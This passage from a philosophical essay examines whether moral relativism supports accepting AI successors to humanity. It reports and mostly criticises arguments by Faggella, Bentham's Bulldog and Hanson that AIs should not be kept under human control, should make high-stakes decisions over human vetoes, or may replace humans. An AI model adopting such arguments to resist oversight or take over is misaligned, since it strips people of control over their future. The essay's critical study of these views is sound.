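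The collaborators might appeal to moral principles they share with the aliens. Williams points out that even shared principles might not tell the two species how to live together. The two species might do best to agree not to attack each other and to live apart. But if they have to live together, the aliens may be able to show, by those principles, that tolerating human prejudices leads to injustice. The collaborators would then have to agree to give up their prejudices.

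Williams supposes only at the end of the essay that the aliens might go further. Perhaps they know our history well and conclude that human prejudices can't be reformed, and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He doesn't claim that fair-minded aliens would have to think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he doesn't see how reluctant collaborators could be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at this point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

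Williams asks this instead of asking who is right because he thinks that people who want to justify every aspect of human life before some higher court will deceive themselves if they believe they have succeeded, or hate themselves when they see that they never will. There is no such court to tell humans whether they may go on existing. Someone who has to join the resisters or the collaborators is a participant, in Harrison's sense, and needs values of her own to decide, which can include loyalty to other humans.

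Williams doesn't think that this loyalty justifies everything people do in its name. He acknowledges that group loyalties often come with lies and violence, and that critics of speciesism are often right to object to particular ways humans treat animals. So the resisters can refuse to let the aliens remove them and consistently think it would be wrong to torture an alien.

### Two replies

In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer says we should ignore the tribal instinct to stand by our own group "right or wrong" and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever decide that humans had to go. But he thinks we should accept that decision if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

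This answer assumes that loyalty doesn't help make an act right, which is what Williams disputes. Williams also doesn't have to endorse loyalty "right or wrong". A father can refuse to let a surgeon kill his daughter to save five strangers without claiming that anything he might do for her is justified.

The comparison with racism is most convincing when a group uses loyalty as an excuse to dominate others, and the resisters aren't trying to dominate the aliens. But if human survival would condemn a thousand other planets to misery, many people would think loyalty was not enough, and Williams doesn't explain how much weight it should have. Singer seems right to press him on this.

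The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues, in an essay on what we would owe to radically enhanced beings, that belonging to a species is morally arbitrary, only a matter of being able to interbreed or of having certain chromosomes. He imagines discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not be very bothered, and he takes this to show that species doesn't really matter to us. Grau replies that it shows only that the biologist's concept doesn't matter, since we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human beings in the ordinary sense. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

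Grau's reply seems right, but it is awkward for anyone who appeals to loyalty to oppose all AI successors. If people made of silicon could be human in the ordinary sense, perhaps machines that had lived among us for generations, spoken Welsh and looked after our parents could also come to count as some of us. The provers, who are interested only in proof, seem much worse candidates.

Savulescu also considers beings who try to kill humans for the sake of a better world. He thinks self-interest could justify humans in resisting, just as someone might have most reason to desert even if morality required him to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who reject the human prejudice can defend resistance on moral grounds. Elsewhere in his essay, Savulescu says that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than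 continue the human line".

### Loyalty and relativism

Williams's essay defends resistance, but he does not derive it from relativism. The reason to resist is loyalty to human beings, a value most humans have. His denial of a cosmic point of view removes one argument for giving way but doesn't supply that loyalty. A relativist in the sect that wants to make way for better mathematicians may not feel it, and relativism gives her no reason to develop it.

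An objectivist could also accept the defence. She might think it true for everyone that people may put their own kind first, within limits, as parents may put their own children first. She would then have to allow the provers a similar loyalty to one another, but this wouldn't oblige humans to surrender. Savulescu suggests that Williams's case depends on his view that people have a reason to do something only if what they already care about could move them to do it. Grau answers that even if some reasons don't depend on what people already care about, humans might have such a reason to care about humanity.

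Singer and Savulescu don't argue from relativism either. Singer appeals to what is right, and Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever we care about. They are willing to consider that humans should make way because they think some outcomes are better than others, not because they think the aliens' standard is as good as ours.

Singer's principles probably give the engineer at the power grid good reason to shut the provers down. Singer would accept the end of humanity only to avoid much greater injustice and misery, and the provers starve billions of people for the sake of theorems. They could be the better outcome only if their lives were good enough to outweigh that harm, and nothing in the example suggests that they enjoy anything. Savulescu's view may favor the provers somewhat more, since Grau quotes him as accepting that, on one version of his view,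 smarter people have more of a right to live. Williams's resisters can cut the power without comparing the two kinds of life.

The choice would be harder if the successors were the machines with a wide range of human values and, after long study, they gently proposed that humans have no more children. Singer would ask whether the world would be better as a result. Williams would allow the engineer to refuse because she is on the side of human beings, though she might have to consider whether the machines had become human beings too.

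## Arguments made today for accepting AI successors

Singer and Savulescu use mostly imaginary cases to discuss the replacement of humanity, but some people in the AI industry now recommend it. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher from a major AI company told Vox that it would be fine if no humans survived. He said AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

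*Alignment and succession*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two kinds of "successionism". Control successionists think AIs, rather than humans, should steer the future. Experiential successionists think a universe of AIs without humans or other organic life could be better than a human one. Faggella seems to accept both views.

### Moral superiors

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. His argument, as Vox reports it, goes roughly like this:

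1. What matters most is consciousness and the moral value it makes possible, whatever kind of being has them.
2. AIs could one day have far more of both than humans, and so become our moral superiors.
3. It is wrong to hold back beings who would bring about more of what matters most.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to keep AIs under human control or to align them with human values, even if humans die out.

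The case for accepting AI successors does not depend on relativism, and relativism would weaken it. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes Faggella as saying that opposable thumbs will not be the "eternal locus of all moral value". Someone who says this believes in a ranking of beings that holds for everyone. If relativism is correct, AIs can be morally superior only relative to some standard, and people with a different standard need not step aside. Vox's reporter objects, much as Williams did, that value is always value to someone.

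This doesn't refute Faggella, since a relativist could share his enthusiasm for machine consciousness. But she would be stating her own values, and her neighbours could hold different ones without being mistaken. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, also traces the danger to a doctrine other than relativism. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

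"Moral superiors" could also mean two different things. It could mean that AIs would behave better than humans, by being more honest and compassionate. But a saint has no right to her neighbour's house, and she would hardly want to starve him to get it. It could instead mean that the lives of AIs would be worth more than human lives. The argument then also depends on the claim that beings whose lives are worth more may replace everyone else, which some utilitarians accept and many other people reject.

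Calling some successors worthy implies that others are unworthy. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that Faggella wants successors to have consciousness and autopoiesis, the ability to generate themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* has a similar list, which includes consciousness, art, curiosity and being distinct individuals. The provers build more of their own kind and are curious about mathematics, but nothing in the example suggests that they are conscious, so they would probably fail Faggella's test. Anyone who applies such a test no longer treats all moral codes as equally good.

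Faggella wants more of what he calls "potentia". *Alignment and succession* criticises attempts to reduce everything people value to one quantity, such as complexity, because random noise is maximally complex on one standard definition. A reader who commented on the essay understands potentia as something richer, the growth of complex life in a way that respects human individuality. On that reading, a successor that starved a baker would not be worthy.

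Another commenter imagines that in fifty years a man might find his AI companion more compassionate and intelligent than himself, and prefer to leave it behind as his descendant instead of having children. He would be judging by ordinary human standards rather than a cosmic ranking, and a relativist who values personal choice could respect his decision. But he would be choosing only for himself, and other people may still want grandchildren.

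The writer Ginevera Davis has proposed "cosmic alignment", designing AI to pursue values beyond present human understanding. It is hard to see how anyone could tell that such values were better than ours. A patient can trust a surgeon whose methods she doesn't understand, because they both want her to live, but someone who hands the future to an AI with incomprehensible values has no shared aim by which to check the results.

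### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, tries to explain when people could reasonably trust AIs with moral questions. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote this personal guest post as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If there are objective moral truths, people should follow them, even if they seem alien.
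2. If there are none, people should follow a reasonable compromise among human values.
3. Reflective and well-tested AIs would be better than humans at working out what to do in either case, and at doing it.
4. Therefore, humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to such AIs.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand anything to the provers. Before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, are good at philosophy, have made good decisions when less was at stake, and will go on revising their values. The provers would fail the last test, because they would never give up proof for anything else.

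Reflective AIs might find moral truths that humans would hate. They might conclude, for example, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans who learned such a truth would probably not act on it, and counts that as a reason to let the AIs decide.

One argument for following alien truths is an analogy. Suppose a woman is about to drink something that she doesn't know is poisoned. She wouldn't want to drink it if she knew, so she already has a reason not to. Similarly, the argument goes, if people would pursue some aim after further reflection, they have a reason to pursue it now.

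The analogy seems weak because the woman already wants to live, and learning about the poison only helps her do so. If she learned that reflection would make her stop caring about her children, she might sensibly decide not to reflect. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that she would be mistaken if there were an objective truth about what she should care about. But then her reason to reflect would come from that objective truth, which relativists deny exists.

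### If there are no moral truths to find

In that case, Bentham's Bulldog expects the AIs to produce an upgraded version of human values. They might act as if they answered to a parliament of the moral theories people would accept after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would become totalists, who want the greatest total welfare, 30% would think, roughly, that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would count an extra life as good only if its welfare was above a certain level. The AIs would then give these views seats in those proportions and look for a compromise.

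Bentham's Bulldog hopes AIs will discover moral truths that give everyone reason to follow them. Relativists believe in moral truths, but not of that kind, so relativism leads to the parliament, which represents only human values. This argument requires humans to accept alien ends only if *objectivism* is true, so it doesn't support the claim that they must accept those ends because morality is relative.

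The remaining argument is that AIs would serve human values better than humans do. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world without AI guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world, partly because people rarely act on moral arguments. This may be true by many human standards. But some people value governing themselves for its own sake, and they would find even a very well-run compromise world lacking. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results, but if relativism is correct, people who disagree need not be mistaken.

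The parliament also depends on the moral principle that everyone's reflective views should count equally, which Callcut's warriors would presumably reject. Bentham's Bulldog approvingly quotes a passage about the AI model Claude in which Anthropic allows for a lack of agreement. The company hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise a consensus that would emerge from humanity's moral traditions. If there is neither, it wants Claude to follow ideals such as honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone's interests. Anthropic chose those ideals, so even this last resort relies on a standard that somebody already holds.

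Bentham's Bulldog argues that past societies made terrible moral errors, and that ours is probably making some too. A relativist can't say that those societies fell short of a universal standard, but can accept that people can fail by their own standards. Someone who hates cruelty may never have thought about how much wild animals suffer, and an AI could point this out to her.

If AIs are wise, we have good reason to ask them for advice. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to do more than advise, because people would probably ignore the advice, and compares letting humans veto wise AIs to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But the beginner and Carlsen both want to win the game. If there are no moral truths to find, a person who rejects an AI's advice may understand it and still want something else.

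Another worry is that reflection would force messy human values into a coherent system. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality requires coherent values, people should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy will see nothing important about coherence and won't impose it. The second part of this reply is doubtful, because an AI could know that rationality doesn't require coherence and still prefer it.

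Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Many people who care mainly about life near Earth might accept this. But the deal, like a pact with the provers, would be safe only if the AIs still had a reason to keep it once they no longer needed human consent.

Finally, Bentham's Bulldog suspects that AIs will end up making most decisions anyway. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, heard the same expectation in San Francisco from a man who builds AI at a large company. He told her that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option. If he is right, nobody needs a moral argument for AI rule. But people who expect it can still resist it, and they need not think it ought to happen.

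### Descendants with changed values

Bentham's Bulldog has one more reply to people who fear alien values. Either somebody locks human values in place, which would be terrifying, or they will drift over long periods until they too are alien to us. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In *AI is Acceleration*, he writes that most issues people have with AI are really issues with the future, which AI might bring about sooner. His view suggests this argument:

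1. Descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved.
2. Their ancestors usually supported them anyway, often at great cost.
3. Future AIs are our descendants.
4. People should treat AI descendants as they treat human ones.
5. Therefore, people should support AIs and let their values change, even if they disapprove.

Hanson does not state the fourth premise in these words, but the argument needs a norm of even treatment like it. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson suggests that people "other" AIs partly out of prejudice and partly out of fear of change, and he published another post, "Don't Other AIs", in September 2026. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several of Hanson's debates, including one with the AI researcher Katja Grace. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace asks whether people should try to reduce the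 risk that their descendants will forget what matters to people now. Hanson answers that this seems neither feasible nor fair, and asks why descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do.

Hanson's argument comes closer to an appeal to tolerance than those of Faggella and Bentham's Bulldog, since he wants people to put up with values they may reject. But he bases this demand on the norm of even treatment. Objectivists can accept his first premise, which is a historical version of descriptive relativism. They can also accept the norm if they think it unfair to treat a mind worse because it runs on a computer. A relativist can reject the norm if her own standard allows loyalty to humanity.

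Even someone who accepts the norm need not tolerate the provers. Most parents let their children choose a different religion or career, but they would call the police if a son planned to burn down the house with the family inside. Someone who held the provers to the same standard would stop them too.

The third premise also does little to support the argument. Hanson uses "descendant" as a technical term for anything that inherits features from an earlier thing in a process of selection. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he accepts that if a person kicks pebbles into other pebbles, the pebbles that were hit are technically that person's descendants, though not very valuable ones. So being a descendant can't be enough to make something deserve support. A reader commented that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such.

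Hanson himself thinks some descendants are more worth indulging than others. He favours those who inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to other descendants, and seem likely to spread in many different circumstances. The provers inherit little besides an interest in mathematics, and they starve all our other descendants. The machines with a wide range of human values would meet these criteria much better.

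One might argue that we should not prevent our descendants from changing their values, since we are glad our ancestors didn't keep theirs fixed. But we can be glad that something happened without thinking that anyone had a duty to let it happen. For example, a woman can be glad that her parents missed the last train on the night they met without thinking that they had a duty to miss it.

We also don't know how much our ancestors would have objected to us. In another debate that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and find much in it to value, and that most people from the past would come to endorse the end of slavery. Hanson lists changes they might have hated, such as neglect of their gods, family lines and elders. Perhaps they would have disliked some modern changes and welcomed others. But they could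 have recognised us as people who love their children and enjoy music, and the provers would leave nobody who does either.

### A cosmic paradox of tolerance

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that a tolerant society must be prepared to defend itself. He claimed a right to suppress intolerant philosophies, by force if necessary, because their followers might refuse to argue and use their fists or pistols instead. But he thought suppression would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion could keep these philosophies in check.

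Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply a similar idea to AI in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They care about the welfare of all minds, including minds that run on computers and have values nothing like ours. They call their argument "something like a cosmic paradox of tolerance", and it can be set out like this:

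1. A future with many different kinds of minds and civilisations is better than a uniform one.
2. Most possible minds do not value such diversity.
3. A superintelligence that didn't value it would probably take all the resources it could reach and leave no room for anyone else.
4. Therefore, people who value diversity should not hand control of the future to such a mind.

Popper worried about people who refuse to argue. The provers might be willing to argue about theorems and still take the wheat fields, so the danger here is what they would do with power. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a diverse civilisation might one day want to include some minds that care nothing for diversity, with suitable guardrails. Such a civilisation could perhaps include a few provers, as long as nobody gave them the power to starve their neighbours.

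A relativist who values tolerance can use this argument, because the first premise only has to be true relative to her own standard and the next two are predictions. She can therefore oppose the provers for the sake of tolerance without being inconsistent.

A relativist can accept that diversity is relative too. In a parable by Soares, an AI engineer points out that humans would seem just as single-minded to a machine that wanted only titanium cubes, since they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never use one for cubes. Similarly, the provers could count as diverse because no two of their theorems are alike. Which differences count as diversity depends on what people care about, and the relativist cares about differences between lives. The AI in the parable fills the universe with complicated puppet shows that nobody is there to watch, and she can call this a terrible waste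 by her own standard, whatever the AI's standard implies.

Valuing diversity would not by itself protect humanity, because a successor could replace humans with a thousand alien civilisations and make the universe more varied. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider killing everyone alive today a tragedy in its own right, and most people would probably give that as their first reason against replacing humanity.

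### The successionists' reply

Successionists can answer that human control is the greater threat to diversity. As Lantz paraphrases him, Hanson fears that to keep their descendants from changing much, people would have to coordinate worldwide and stay in the solar system, where civilisation would slowly decay. Otherwise our descendants could fill a million galaxies, although they would seem very weird to us. He expects AIs to carry on human quarrels, from Plato against Aristotle to *Star Trek* against *Star Wars*, because people are making them in their own image. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, takes a similar view in his episode of Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory. He thinks losing our species would be less tragic than squandering the chance of a "vastly more diverse and potent future".

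This is a good reply because it appeals to the same value as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The remaining dispute is mostly factual and concerns whether AIs would leave room for anyone else. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, dismisses an AI that wants only paperclips as a cartoonish extreme that evolution would not favour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to their book, Hanson (2025) summarises one of the book's core claims, that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it evolved or was trained. If that is right, human descendants in strange circumstances might also want almost anything, so keeping AIs out of power would not guarantee a future we would like.

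Yudkowsky and Soares accept some of this. They think locking civilisation into the values of twenty-first-century humans would be dystopian, and they want humanity to build superintelligence someday, after learning much more. Hanson doubts that waiting would help. Lantz paraphrases him as saying that if people in 1960 had thought about computers for 20 years before building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. But engineers in 1960 could replace a bad computer, while nobody could bring the baker back after the provers had starved him. People who wait can still build successors later, unless the delay becomes permanent, as Hanson fears it might.

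*Alignment and succession* encourages people to defend their own part of the universe and tells them they may have goals "just because you have them". A commenter on the essay asks why AI researchers shouldn't then pursue their goal of building powerful AI, and why the AI shouldn't pursue its goal of taking over the universe.

This objection is fair if the essay means that everyone has this permission, like the right Mussolini claimed for every ideology. But a relativist who opposes the provers doesn't need a permission that everyone shares, since she can judge the researchers by her own standard, and probably by theirs too. The commenter also predicts that succession will follow if everyone pursues their own desires, but that depends on whether enough people want to prevent it and act while they still can.
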